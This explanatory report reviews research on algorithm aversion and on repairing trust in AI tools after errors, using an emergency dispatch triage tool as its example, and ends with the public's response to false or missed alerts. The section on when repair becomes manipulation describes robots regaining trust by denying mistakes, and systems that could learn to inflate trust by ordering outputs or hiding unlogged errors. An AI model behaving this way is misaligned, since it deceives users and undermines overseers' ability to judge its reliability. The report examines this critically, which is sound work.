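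*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 people, examines when people prefer an AI and when they prefer a human. It measures the preference with Cohen's d, the difference between average responses to the AI and to the human in standard deviations. People preferred the AI (d = 0.27) when they thought it more capable than a human and saw no need to tailor the decision to the individual. Otherwise, they preferred the human (d = −0.50). One severe error might lead a dispatcher who preferred the tool to prefer a human instead, by making her think the tool is less capable. But the meta-analysis compares different situations, so it doesn't show that one person's preference would change that much.

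Two other meta-analyses found a modest preference for humans overall. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, combined 287 results from 119,358 people and found an average effect of −0.15. At that value, a randomly chosen response to an AI is more favourable than a randomly chosen response to a human about 46% of the time. A meta-analysis by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela covered 440 results from 172 studies, and its published statistical output, *Descriptive Statistics*, lists an average of −0.21.

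Both found that aversion has declined. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, the average was −0.42 for 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 from 2020 onwards. Since 2020, people have judged AI about as favourably as humans when researchers asked what they thought of it (0.02), but less favourably when researchers measured their feelings (−0.17) or behaviour (−0.19). The data end in 2023, so they are weak evidence of how people respond to today's much more capable systems.

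For a dispatch centre, the most relevant result is that people hardly minded AI that left decisions to humans. The average was −0.05 for AI with limited autonomy and −0.28 for AI with extensive autonomy. Li and colleagues also found that people accepted AI that gives advice more than AI that acts by itself.

However, much of what these meta-analyses measure is not aversion in the strict sense. In 275 of Zehnle and colleagues' 440 results, the coding does not show whether the AI was better or worse than the human. The AI performed better in only 35 results, and in those the preference for humans was small and not statistically significant (−0.11). Aversion was strongest (−0.53) when the AI performed worse, which is when preferring a human is reasonable. These averages also mostly describe how people respond to AI in general, so a decline in aversion doesn't show that people have become more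 forgiving after a severe error.

Evidence is mixed on whether people's aversion to algorithms grows with the stakes. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) told students that an algorithm would succeed 70% of the time and a human expert 60%, and paid them €4 for a success. The odds were the same in all six scenarios, but some students read about driving, medical scans or criminal cases, and others about dating, recipes or weather forecasts. Students chose the human more often when the consequences were more serious.

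These students lost only 40 cents on average by choosing the human, so some may have accepted that loss to express a view about who should read medical scans. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, aversion was somewhat stronger for high-stakes tasks (−0.28) than for low-stakes ones (−0.17), but the difference was not significant. The average for law and public safety was −0.45, based on just 28 results.

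### Why people might judge an algorithm more harshly

One common explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect. *Barriers and Facilitators to Health Care AI Adoption* reports that some respondents to a Welsh survey of the public and health workers wanted AI to be 100% accurate before anyone used it in care. The airline forecasts also show that people can expect far too much of a model. But Dietvorst and colleagues found no support for a related idea, that people choose the human because they think a human is more likely to make a perfect forecast. Participants in every condition thought the model was more likely to make one.

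Another explanation is that people judge whatever is new more harshly. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) told 1,199 people about errors by a human or an algorithm and varied which of the two was the usual choice. They described the usual choice as having been in place for 10 years, used by 85% of comparable organisations, and relied on by the system.

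In one story, either an admissions officer or an algorithm had to pick out 30 students who would fail to graduate, and missed 16. In the other, either an analyst or an algorithm had to find 30 faulty loudspeakers, and missed 12. Participants then said whether humans or algorithms should do the job in future. The table shows how many recommended whichever had made the errors.

| | Recommended the human who erred | Recommended the algorithm that erred |
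|---|---|---|
| Students, humans usual | 55% | 11% |
| Students, algorithms usual | 18% | 19% |
| Loudspeakers, humans usual | 48% | 6% |
| Loudspeakers, algorithms usual | 7% | 31% |

When humans were the usual choice, participants were far more willing to keep a human who had erred than an algorithm with the same record. When algorithms were the usual choice, this difference disappeared in one story and reversed in the other. Participants still rated the algorithm's errors as more serious and worrying than the human's, but the gap was only 0.2 to 0.3 points on a six-point scale, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 when humans were the usual choice.

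This is the best experimental evidence of a double standard described here, because the errors were identical misses. But it is not purely evidence of a bias towards the familiar, because participants had some reason to favour the usual choice. Ten years of use suggests that a method works, and replacing something the system depends on is expensive. The stories were also hypothetical.

If the pattern carries over to dispatch, a centre is most likely to drop a tool over one error in the tool's first year or two. Later, the centre may be too willing to keep it. Nearly a third of participants recommended the usual algorithm for loudspeakers after it had missed 40% of the faults, and a director who has relied on a tool for ten years could be just as lenient about a type of emergency it regularly misses.

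Betrayal is a third proposed cause. People can mind a harm more when it comes from something they trusted to protect them than when it comes from bad luck. Kormylo, Adjerid and colleagues, in *Till Tech Do Us Part*, examine the role of betrayal in people's use of algorithms. Economists usually measure betrayal aversion by asking people how likely a good outcome has to be before they take a gamble. The measure is how much better the odds have to be when another person decides the outcome than when a lottery does.

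Li and colleagues cite work by Vanneste and Puranam (2024) that links feeling betrayed to seeing AI as an agent and not just a tool. Betrayal is therefore a poor explanation for judging a tool more harshly than a person, because a human colleague is more clearly an agent than any software. It might explain why people react more strongly to a talking assistant than to a coloured mark on a screen.

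People also tend to assume that algorithms can't learn from their mistakes, which is true of a tool that nobody updates. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven studies that this assumption is part of why people avoid algorithms.

Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, distinguishes between people who avoid algorithms because they believe them to be less able and people who avoid them because they dislike choosing them. A centre can show dispatchers accuracy figures, which may change the belief but probably not the dislike. Someone who acts on the dislike in an experiment loses part of a bonus, but a dispatcher who does so puts patients at risk. Her dislike of software is therefore no reason to reject a rating she believes to be right.

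### Who takes the blame when a person works with AI

Most of these experiments compare a person with an algorithm, but in a dispatch centre the two work together, so when a dispatcher follows a wrong rating from the tool, both have made a mistake.

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) studied human errors that another person or a tool could catch. They asked 166 people to imagine being patients while watching a video of a technician scanning a leg for blood clots. The technician either made two errors and corrected them or made none, and the scan always succeeded. In one version, the technician checked the scan against a reference book. In the others, an AI either monitored the scan automatically or checked it when the technician asked.

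The researchers combined the results with data from an earlier study of academic advisers, 323 people in total. The human expert's errors lowered all eight ratings of the expert. Among the 219 people who saw an AI involved, those errors did not detectably lower trust in the AI or in the human-AI team. The researchers did not directly test whether the expert lost more trust than the AI.

The AI was always right, so participants had no reason to think less of it. The result therefore suggests that people can assign an error to whoever made it, but it doesn't show that they excuse machines. The dispatcher faces the reverse case, in which the tool makes the error and the human fails to catch it.

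Research on medical injuries comes closer to that case. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's account of work by Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), people held a hospital more responsible for an injury, and were more inclined to take legal action, when AI was involved than when only a human doctor was. In a second study, people blamed the hospital less when the doctor actively combined the AI's input with an independent assessment than when the AI did most of the work or produced a result for the doctor to review.

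A dispatcher who sees the AI's rating and then accepts or overrules it is reviewing the AI's output. If she records her own judgement first, the arrangement looks more like the one that drew less blame, but that doesn't mean there will be fewer misses. A centre that calls its tool a partner when its dispatchers accept nearly every rating would be protecting its reputation without protecting its patients.

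Distrust of an AI tool can also make the tool more likely to err. In another study, by Reis and colleagues (2026), described by Cambridge Judge Business School, people who believed they were reporting symptoms to an AI gave worse descriptions than people who believed they were reporting to a doctor. A triage tool that receives poorer information will probably miss more emergencies, and those misses may seem to confirm the distrust.

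Staff have reason to worry about being blamed. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, one psychiatrist expected that a doctor who relied on a machine would still be at fault for a patient's suicide. People in the Welsh survey worried instead that clinicians would blame AI for their own mistakes.

2 Minute Medicine reports on an experiment in which mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When the AI had disagreed with the radiologist, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient, compared with 50.0% when it had agreed. The share siding with the patient was not significantly lower when the AI had agreed than when no AI was used. But when jurors were told how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong, only 34.0% sided with the patient.

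If juries treat dispatchers the same way, a dispatcher who wrongly overrules an "urgent" rating risks much more blame than one who follows a wrong "not urgent" rating. Dispatchers risk little by upgrading a call, since a needless ambulance seldom leads to a lawsuit. Fear of blame would then push them to send more ambulances, which helps patients on an ordinary day but can harm them when ambulances are scarce.

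### How far the findings apply to emergency professionals

Most of the evidence for algorithm aversion comes from studies of students and online volunteers, and the few results on professionals are mixed. In the 2019 work on algorithm appreciation, professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on an algorithm's advice than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Li and colleagues found no significant difference in acceptance between professional and consumer uses of AI, but they were comparing where people use AI, not how expert they are.

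In Ohio State University's experiment, which simulated medical work, the participants were mostly nursing students, and they followed a tool's badly misleading predictions. In another simulation, experienced trauma staff often ignored correct recommendations. Neither experiment compared reactions to a tool's error with reactions to the same error by a colleague. Many of the trauma staff had already made up their minds, so they might have ignored a colleague's advice just as often.

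The experiments on algorithm aversion probably apply more to the medical director than to the dispatchers. Participants who chose a forecaster for all the rounds that counted, or recommended who should do a job in future, made a choice similar to the director's decision to keep or drop the tool. A dispatcher decides about one call, with a caller on the line and evidence of her own. However, Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were more willing to bet on the model against another person than against themselves. This suggests that people resist an algorithm more when it might replace their own judgement, which is more true of dispatchers than of their director.

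The centre can test itself for a double standard by writing up the missed heart attack as a case file in two versions that differ only in whether the tool or a dispatcher made the error. Both versions would give the same past miss rate and the same number of future calls, so that reviewers had no good reason to treat the two differently. The centre could then give supervisors from other services one version each, at random, and ask whether the tool or dispatcher should keep rating calls. About 20 reviewers per version would probably be enough to reveal a gap as large as the one in the admissions story when humans were the usual choice.

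## Restoring users' trust to the level the tool deserves

Suppose the director has stopped using the tool for calls with a language barrier, and tests on old recordings confirm that it does worse on them, missing 30% of emergencies compared with 0.3% on other calls. Two months later the supplier delivers an update that cuts the 30% to 5%, and the director wants dispatchers to use the tool on these calls again. She should aim for dispatchers to trust the tool as much as its updated accuracy justifies, which on some calls means less than they did before the error.

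The override rule measures how much trust the tool deserves. The table shows how strong a dispatcher's evidence of an emergency should be before she overrules a "not urgent" rating. It assumes that one missed emergency is as bad as 50 needless dispatches, that 5% of calls of each kind are emergencies, and that the tool correctly rates 98% of the rest "not urgent".

| Calls | Miss rate | Evidence needed to overrule "not urgent" |
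|---|---|---|
| No language barrier, before and after the update | 0.3% | 124 times as common in missed emergencies |
| Language barrier, as dispatchers believed before the error | 0.3% | 124 times |
| Language barrier, in fact, before the update | 30% | 1.2 times |
| Language barrier, after the update | 5% | 7.4 times |

Dispatchers should overrule the tool on calls with a language barrier far more readily than they did before the error, even though it now handles these calls better than it ever has. The tool hasn't changed on other calls, so it deserves as much trust there as before.

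The centre has to find the cause first, then change the tool or limit its use. It can then tell dispatchers which calls the problem affected, let them see how the tool now performs on such calls, and measure their reliance again. If it messages dispatchers before it knows the cause, it can't give them a reason to trust the tool. Any figures it shares should include their uncertainty. If the 5% comes from 10 misses in 200 recorded emergencies, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 9%.

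### Apologies and promises in a simulated evacuation

Much of the research on trust repair concerns what a robot should tell people after it makes a mistake. Robinette, Howard and Wagner tested this online with 480 people in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*. Each participant followed a virtual robot through an office building to a meeting room. The robot led one group straight there and took everyone else on a detour through another room. Participants then read that a fire alarm had gone off and that they would not survive unless they got out quickly. They had 30 seconds. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while signs pointed to a marked exit about as far away.

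The researchers excluded people who had taken part before or left too many questions unanswered. They then excluded the 29% of the remaining participants who could not recall the robot's message, which left 319. In the emergency, 71% of the 56 participants whose robot had gone straight to the meeting room followed it, compared with 24% of the 58 whose robot had taken the detour and displayed no message. For the other groups, the robot took the detour and displayed a speech bubble, either when it reached the meeting room or during the emergency.

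| Speech bubble | When it appeared | More people followed than after a detour with no message? |
|---|---|---|
| Apology for the delay | On arrival | Not significantly (p = 0.086) |
| Promise to guide better "next time" | On arrival | Not significantly (p = 0.144) |
| Empty | During the emergency | Not significantly (p = 0.110) |
| Apology for the delay | During the emergency | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Promise to guide better "this time" | During the emergency | Yes (p < 0.001) |
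| "This exit is closer" | During the emergency | Yes (p < 0.001) |

The three messages that worked made people about as willing to follow the robot as if it had never taken the detour. Robinette and colleagues suggest that a promise about "next time" may seem empty because there may be no next time. They advise that a robot wait to address its mistake until people next have to decide whether to trust it.

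The evidence for this advice is stronger for promises than for apologies. The late promise worked significantly better than the early one (p = 0.003), but the late apology did not (p = 0.089). The groups that saw a speech bubble had only 25 to 41 people each. Excluding people who forgot the message may also have exaggerated the effect of the late messages, because people who ignored the robot during the emergency were probably less likely to remember what it displayed. In the 2016 mock fire, people followed a robot that had made a similar detour, even though it had not apologized.

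The messages persuaded people to trust the robot without giving them a good reason to. The exit it called closer was not necessarily closer, and participants didn't check. Nobody had repaired the robot between the detour and the promise. It did lead people to an exit, but the same messages would presumably have been just as persuasive if it had been leading them to a blocked room.

A centre can use the same timing to give dispatchers true information. A dispatcher who hears about the blind spot at a morning briefing may not get a call with a language barrier until days later. The software could instead show a note beside the rating on each such call: "Missed 10 of 200 emergencies like this in testing." The virtual evacuation suggests that people are more likely to act on information they see at the moment of decision, although it tested only messages that encouraged trust.

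### Explaining the cause, and repair after severe or repeated errors

Across many experiments, messages after an error do little to restore trust. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of 22 studies with 3,763 participants. Because trust often recovers without help, every study included a comparison group that received no repair attempt. Apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood considers the overall effect too small to be useful in practice. *AI apology* (2025), a critical review, finds inconsistencies in the research on apologies by AI systems and calls for more attention to long-term outcomes.

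How well an explanation works depends partly on the cause it gives. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), participants ran into a hazard while relying on a human or robotic partner. If the partner explained that it had failed to detect the threat, this repaired every aspect of the partner's perceived trustworthiness. If the partner explained that it had knowingly taken the fastest route despite the risk, people regained confidence in its ability but not in its goodwill or integrity. The results were the same for human and robotic partners.

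A triage tool's miss can also result from a choice. Suppose the supplier set a high threshold for "urgent" to limit false alarms, and the woman's risk score fell just below it. Telling dispatchers that the tool "failed to detect" her heart attack might restore more trust, but they would then expect better detection to solve the problem, when somebody has to decide whether to accept more false alarms. The centre should tell them about the threshold, even though this may restore less trust.

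Trust seems to be harder to repair after severe errors. Freel and colleagues cite work by Correia and colleagues, who found explanations largely ineffective when a robot's error had serious consequences. Freel and colleagues also suspect that the usual repair methods may fail after a severe error late in an interaction, but their own experiment didn't test any.

Trust is also harder to repair after repeated errors. In another study by Esterwood and Robert, reported by the World Economic Forum (2023), a robot made three mistakes and tried to repair trust after each. By the third mistake, no strategy fully restored participants' view of it as trustworthy. Their wariness may have been justified. Under the stopping rule described earlier, a third miss within 82 emergencies is enough to suspend a tool, so an apology that fully restored trust at that point would be dangerous.

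### Winning people back to an algorithm

Researchers who study algorithm aversion look for ways to get people to use an algorithm that outperforms them. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments that tested such methods. The average effect was 0.23 standard deviations. Changes to the setting in which people use the algorithm had the largest effect, at 0.55.

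A centre should be careful with these results, because an intervention that reduces aversion may also make people follow bad advice. Capogrosso and colleagues see promise in telling people how many others found an algorithm useful, or in presenting the task as more objective. Both would presumably raise acceptance of a tool whether or not it has a blind spot.

Letting people adjust the output is one of the best-known interventions. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict how high school students had ranked on a maths test, with a bonus of up to $5 for accuracy. Participants knew that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose to use the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, but 76% did when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In a later study with 816 people,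 the size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. When no adjustment was allowed, 47% chose the model, compared with 68% when they could adjust by up to 2 percentiles and 71% when the limit was 5 or 10.

Another of their studies, with 818 people, is closer to trust repair because everyone saw the forecasts go wrong before choosing again. Participants who had been forced to accept the model's forecasts became less satisfied and less confident once they learned how large the errors were. Those who could adjust the forecasts did not lose satisfaction or confidence, even though they had performed no better. For the next round, 30% of the people who had been able to adjust the forecasts chose to rely on the model alone, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to.

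Limiting adjustments also improved accuracy. In the second round, people who could move each forecast by at most 10 percentiles were off by an average of 17.9 percentiles. Those who could change forecasts freely were off by 20.3, and those who ignored the model were off by 24.5.

That last result doesn't carry over to severe errors. To catch a heart attack the tool missed, a dispatcher must be free to raise "not urgent" to "urgent", the largest adjustment she can make. Dietvorst and colleagues note that large adjustments can help when people know something the algorithm does not. Dispatchers can already overrule every rating, so the main thing a centre can do here is protect that freedom. If it responded to a missed heart attack by demanding a written reason for every override, it could lose both the corrections and some of the dispatchers' goodwill.

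### Showing that the tool has improved

People are also more willing to use an algorithm when they can see it improving. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, asked 300 people to choose between a psychologist's and an algorithm's assessment of someone's personality, with a possible $1 bonus for picking the accurate one. When participants knew nothing about the algorithm's record, 26.7% chose it. When they read that it had been right 80% of the time, 50.5% did. The share rose to 66.3% when they read that it had been right 60% of the time in its first three months, 70% in its first six months and 80% in its first year.

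The extra confidence was justified, because those figures imply that the algorithm was right 90% of the time in the second half of the year, if it made the same number of assessments every month. In a related study with 400 people, the improving record raised trust in the algorithm from 4.48 to 5.00 on a seven-point scale, about the same as trust in a psychologist.

More worryingly, Reich and colleagues found that a label can make people choose software more often, even when they have no information about its accuracy. The researchers asked 200 people whether they themselves or a piece of software should judge the quality of an artwork. When the software was called an "algorithm", 43.6% chose it, and when it was called a "machine learning algorithm", 66.7% did. Many triage tools are machine-learning algorithms, but telling users that a tool "learns" when nobody retrains it would be a misleading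 way to restore trust.

The errors in these studies were poor personality assessments, bad dates and unsold art, but severe errors are so rare that dispatchers may not be able to see any improvement for themselves. The tool misses one or two of the 450 emergencies a year without a language barrier, and nobody would notice if an update halved that. Improvement is easier to see in the tool's blind spot, emergencies with a language barrier. There are 50 of these a year, so cutting the miss rate from 30% to 5% would reduce misses from 15 to two or three. The centre can show this without waiting a year by playing dispatchers a sample of the old recordings with the tool's ratings from before and after the update. The sample should include some emergencies that the tool still misses.

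### Warnings and displays of uncertainty

The director also needs to know whether a warning will make dispatchers more careful about the calls that still cause problems. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested warnings in three experiments. Participants classified images of invented tissue samples by whether most cells were dark or light. A simulated AI gave correct recommendations on 50 of the 60 samples and was always wrong about the other 10, which all had the same mix of dark and light cells. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

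In the first experiment, with 175 students, those told nothing about the AI's accuracy misclassified 29% of the samples in the AI's blind spot. Those who had read that 80% of its recommendations were correct misclassified 20%, and those who had read that 20% were wrong misclassified 13%. Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising the risk of error, but the error rates for the two wordings did not differ significantly.

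The other experiments tested a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. In the second, with 198 people, participants who saw the warning misclassified about 17% of the samples in the blind spot, while those who did not see it misclassified about 30%. In the third, with 243 people, the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. Warned participants got 32% wrong and unwarned ones 35%, whereas people who worked without the AI got 4% wrong.

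After these warnings, participants still had to work out which samples the AI got wrong. A centre that has found the cause can give dispatchers a much more useful warning by naming the affected calls. A specific warning is also less likely to make them doubt good ratings on other calls, but these experiments did not test either claim.

The third experiment also suggests that people can keep making a tool's mistakes after they stop using it. After the AI was switched off, participants who had used it without a warning still misclassified 24% of the samples in its blind spot. Those who had seen the warning misclassified 15%, and those who had never used the AI misclassified 6%. Dispatchers who have spent months accepting "not urgent" ratings for callers they can barely understand may likewise keep underrating such calls after the centre switches the tool off for them. The director should therefore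 review how staff handle these calls as well as how the tool does.

Displaying the tool's uncertainty could warn dispatchers about individual calls, but only if the tool is less confident when it is likely to be wrong. The psychiatric triage chatbots did not show this pattern, and a tool may be just as confident in its blind spots as elsewhere. It is therefore safer to show dispatchers the measured miss rate for each kind of call than the model's own confidence. Explanations of individual recommendations do not reliably help either, since Vicente and Matute cite studies in which such explanations reduced over-reliance and others in which they increased it.

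### Meeting failures in training

People may take a warning more seriously once they have experienced the failure it describes. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested this with 23 engineering students who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During training, half of them also saw it miss two of ten faults.

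In the test that followed, the aid worked perfectly for nine faults and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been told about possible failures, 80% overlooked the fault, compared with 18% of those who had met misses in training. When the aid missed another fault shortly afterwards, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group had learned about as much from one real miss as the others had from training. In a dispatch centre, that first real miss may lead to a death, so it is much better for staff to experience misses in a simulator first.

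The lesson was narrow, however. At the end of the test, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. A fifth of those who followed it had looked up all the information they needed to see that it was wrong. In an earlier experiment at the same laboratory, students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely when no alarm sounded.

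The director wants dispatchers to double-check "not urgent" ratings on calls with a language barrier without losing trust in the tool's other ratings, so the misses shown in training should come from such calls. But training can easily make people overestimate the miss rate. The students saw the aid miss one fault in five, and *Misuse of automation*, a later Berlin study by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, found that failures affect people's behaviour more strongly than good performance does. Trainers should therefore tell dispatchers how often the tool actually misses emergencies on calls with a language barrier.

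*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the field, concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, even in experts. Bahner and colleagues' results are compatible with that, since training reduced one kind of error but didn't affect another. Their experiment had only 23 students, so it can't show how much training would help a dispatch centre, or how long the effect would last once the tool had worked well for months.

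### When repair becomes manipulation

A critic could object that trust repair is manipulation. The virtual robot regained people's trust with a claim about its exit that was not necessarily true, and the label "machine learning" made software more popular without making it more accurate. In *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025), a robot regained trust even when it lied by denying its mistake, as well as when it justified the mistake or promised to do better. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) found that denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did, but discomfort may not stop them from following the next recommendation.

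Freel and colleagues point out that manipulation needn't involve false statements. In their experiment, a severe mistake lowered trust most when it came last, so a designer could inflate trust by ordering a system's outputs to end with correct ones. They did not test this, but they list it among six possible warning signs, along with confident summaries at the end of a session and errors that the system hides or fails to log. They also warn that software trained to maximise engagement or compliance could learn such tricks without anyone intending it. A supplier could order the cases in a demonstration this way, although a dispatch tool has no control over the order of its calls.

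The best reply is that repairing trust is legitimate when it gives users true information about the tool's reliability. One test is whether the message would have been different if the tool were still faulty. A robot programmed to apologise after every detour will do so whether or not anyone has fixed it, so its apology is not evidence that it will perform better. The note about 10 misses in 200 emergencies passes the test, because without the update the number of misses would have been about 60.

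True information can pass this test and still mislead users. The updated tool misses about 0.8% of all emergencies, and a supplier could truthfully advertise that figure while concealing that the tool misses 5% of emergencies when callers have a language barrier. Users need the figures for the kinds of call the tool handles badly, including errors made since the update. Freel and colleagues recommend tamper-proof logs in chronological order, which would let an auditor check that nobody had removed or rearranged the mistakes.

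Manipulating dispatchers with a soothing message could save lives by restoring their trust on calls without a language barrier, where the tool misses far fewer emergencies than the staff do. But the message would also raise their trust on calls where the tool is weak, and it could backfire if they found out they had been manipulated. Robinette and colleagues cite an experiment with a money game in which people forgave an honest mistake after a promise to do better, but did not forgive deliberate deception.

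Because of the harm, the centre itself still owes an apology to the patient's family and to the dispatcher who followed the rating, whatever effect the apology has on trust in the software.

### Measuring again

To find out whether repair has worked, the director should repeat the joint test and count how often dispatchers follow the tool's right and wrong ratings. Suppose that just after the miss, they reject 30% of the right ratings and follow 40% of the wrong ones. If they later reject 10% of the right ratings but follow 70% of the wrong ones, the repair has mostly made them more compliant. If they reject 10% of the right ratings and follow 25% of the wrong ones, it has helped them tell right ratings from wrong ones.

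Several of the experiments on repair could not have detected this difference. In Robinette and colleagues' study, the virtual robot never led anyone the wrong way during the emergency, so they couldn't test whether its apology would have made people follow it into danger. Reich and colleagues measured whether people trusted or chose an algorithm, not whether they rejected its mistakes. Vicente and Matute measured how often people followed wrong advice, and found that a warning that worked in one experiment had little effect in the next.

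The director should measure calls with a language barrier separately, because dispatchers should overrule "not urgent" more often than before the error on those calls and about as often as before on others. She also needs a comparison group, since trust may recover whatever she does. It would be wrong to keep the blind spot from any dispatcher, so she could explain it to everyone at a briefing and show the note beside the rating to a random half. If that half caught more of the tool's misses on calls with a language barrier without rejecting more of its correct ratings, she could give the note to everyone.

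## Keeping the public responsive after a false or missed alert

A centre can brief its dispatchers about a blind spot, show them the tool's mistakes in a simulator and measure how they respond. It can do almost none of this for people who get an evacuation order or an earthquake warning on their phones. The dispatchers imagined earlier handle 2,000 ratings a year, but the public gets far fewer alerts. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed people in the south-eastern United States, where most of the country's tornado deaths occur. Even there, the average respondent's county had only two or three tornado warnings a year. Many people elsewhere will get only a handful of emergency alerts in their lives.

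The public also has little access to the accuracy record. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, point out that the US National Weather Service spreads tornado warnings widely but has no way to tell people afterwards that a warning was false, or why. People have to judge from what they see, which can be misleading. The service counts a warning as correct if a tornado touches down anywhere in the warned area while the warning is in force. Suppose one warning in four is correct, and the tornado's path covers 1% of the warned area. A household then has a 1 in 400 chance of being hit after each warning, so nearly every warning will look unnecessary to the people living there.

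A dispatcher who doubts a rating can ask the caller another question, but someone who gets an earthquake alert 20 seconds before the shaking can only act on it or ignore it. Tornado warnings usually leave a little more time, and 55% of Lim and colleagues' respondents said that after a false alarm they would look for more information before acting on the next warning.

### Evidence for and against a cry-wolf effect

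The cry-wolf effect occurs when people respond less to warnings because earlier ones were false alarms. Researchers usually measure exposure to false alarms with the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings not followed by an event. This ratio is about 75% for US tornado warnings.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) used casualty records to compare tornadoes in parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, after adjusting for other factors. Warning lead time had an effect of about the same size. But casualty records don't show whether people ignored the warnings, and places with many false alarms may differ in ways the model did not account for.

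In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) varied the rate of false alarms between groups in a laboratory task. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid. If they withheld salt and the roads froze, they paid a large penalty. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, the experiment had 354 participants and found a significant but moderate cry-wolf effect. Lowering the false-alarm rate slightly made no significant difference to compliance or decision quality, and decisions were worse at both very high and very low rates.

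Two surveys of what people did after real tornado warnings reached different results on the effect of false alarms. Trainor and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone within about a month of 17 tornadoes or warnings in 11 states. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 people online and found no such relationship. The next table shows both results on a common scale, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published figures.

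| | Change in the odds of acting when the county's false-alarm ratio is 10 percentage points higher |
|---|---|
| Trainor and colleagues | −18% (−28% to −7%) |
| Lim and colleagues, first two surveys | +6% (−3% to +15%) |
| Lim and colleagues, last two surveys | +3% (−6% to +13%) |

The intervals in the first two rows do not overlap, so if both are right, chance alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

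### Why the results differ

Trainor and colleagues' interval is probably too narrow. Everyone in a county has the same false-alarm ratio, so the 804 people have at most 17 different ratios among them, and the researchers report no correction for this. The ratio also included the year of the event being studied. Two of the 17 events were false alarms, which raised those counties' ratios and gave residents less reason to shelter, so part of the relationship could appear even if nobody remembered an earlier false alarm. The researchers also urge significant caution.

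Lim and colleagues' surveys have other weaknesses. Respondents had to recall what they did after a warning, possibly long ago, and may have remembered themselves as more careful than they were. False alarms were also so common in the region (about 87% of warnings in the average respondent's county) that there may have been too few places with accurate warnings for comparison. People who have experienced mostly false alarms might respond differently if most warnings came true.

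Results also depend on what a study counts as action, which can include checking the television. In Trainor and colleagues' data, a false-alarm ratio 10 points higher was associated with 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing, but only 24% lower odds of seeking information or protecting property. A study that counts any action may therefore miss part of a decline in sheltering, which saves lives.

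Another reason for the conflicting results is that people's impressions of how often false alarms occur bear little relation to the actual rate. Lim and colleagues' respondents estimated the false-alarm ratio in their area at 39% on average, less than half the true figure, and their estimates were unrelated to their own county's ratio. When Trainor and colleagues asked people how frequent false alarms were on a scale from 1 to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, although most of the areas had ratios above 50%.

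Studies disagree on how perceived false alarms affect people's responses to warnings. Trainor and colleagues found that the perceived frequency of false alarms did not predict whether respondents acted. A study of Nebraska students cited by Lim and colleagues found that people who perceived more false alarms were less likely to shelter, but in Lim and colleagues' own surveys, such people were more likely to act. The causation in that last result may be reversed, because people who go to the basement at every warning have more occasions to notice that nothing came.

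In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found that people who thought their warning system made more errors, whether false alarms or misses, trusted the Weather Service less. People with less trust were also less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning. Perceptions of error partly reflected the local record. But stated intentions are weak evidence of how people will act. In surveys by Lim and colleagues, 58% of people said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings, and 38% said they would second-guess them.

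People disagree about what a false alarm is. In Trainor and colleagues' interviews, 41% described a reasonable prediction that did not come true, 35% described a warning without good cause, and 7% thought of a siren test or a malfunction. Some people also count warnings that were not issued for their area. *Thinking Outside the Polygon*, by Krocak, Ernst and colleagues, compared Oklahomans' reports with the official warning areas after two storms. People near a tornado warning, or under a different kind of warning, were more likely to believe wrongly that they had been under a tornado warning.

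A modest cry-wolf effect seems likely, because it appeared in a controlled experiment and the casualty records also support it. Its size outside the laboratory is very uncertain. All of this evidence concerns repeated, ordinary false alarms about weather, so we can infer little from it about the effect of one spectacular failure.

### An earthquake that phones underestimated

Google's Android Earthquake Alerts system uses the motion sensors in phones to detect an earthquake's first, weaker waves and warn people before the stronger ones arrive. It sends a quiet "Be Aware" notification for light shaking. For stronger shaking it sends a "Take Action" alert, which fills the screen and sounds an alarm even if the phone is on silent.

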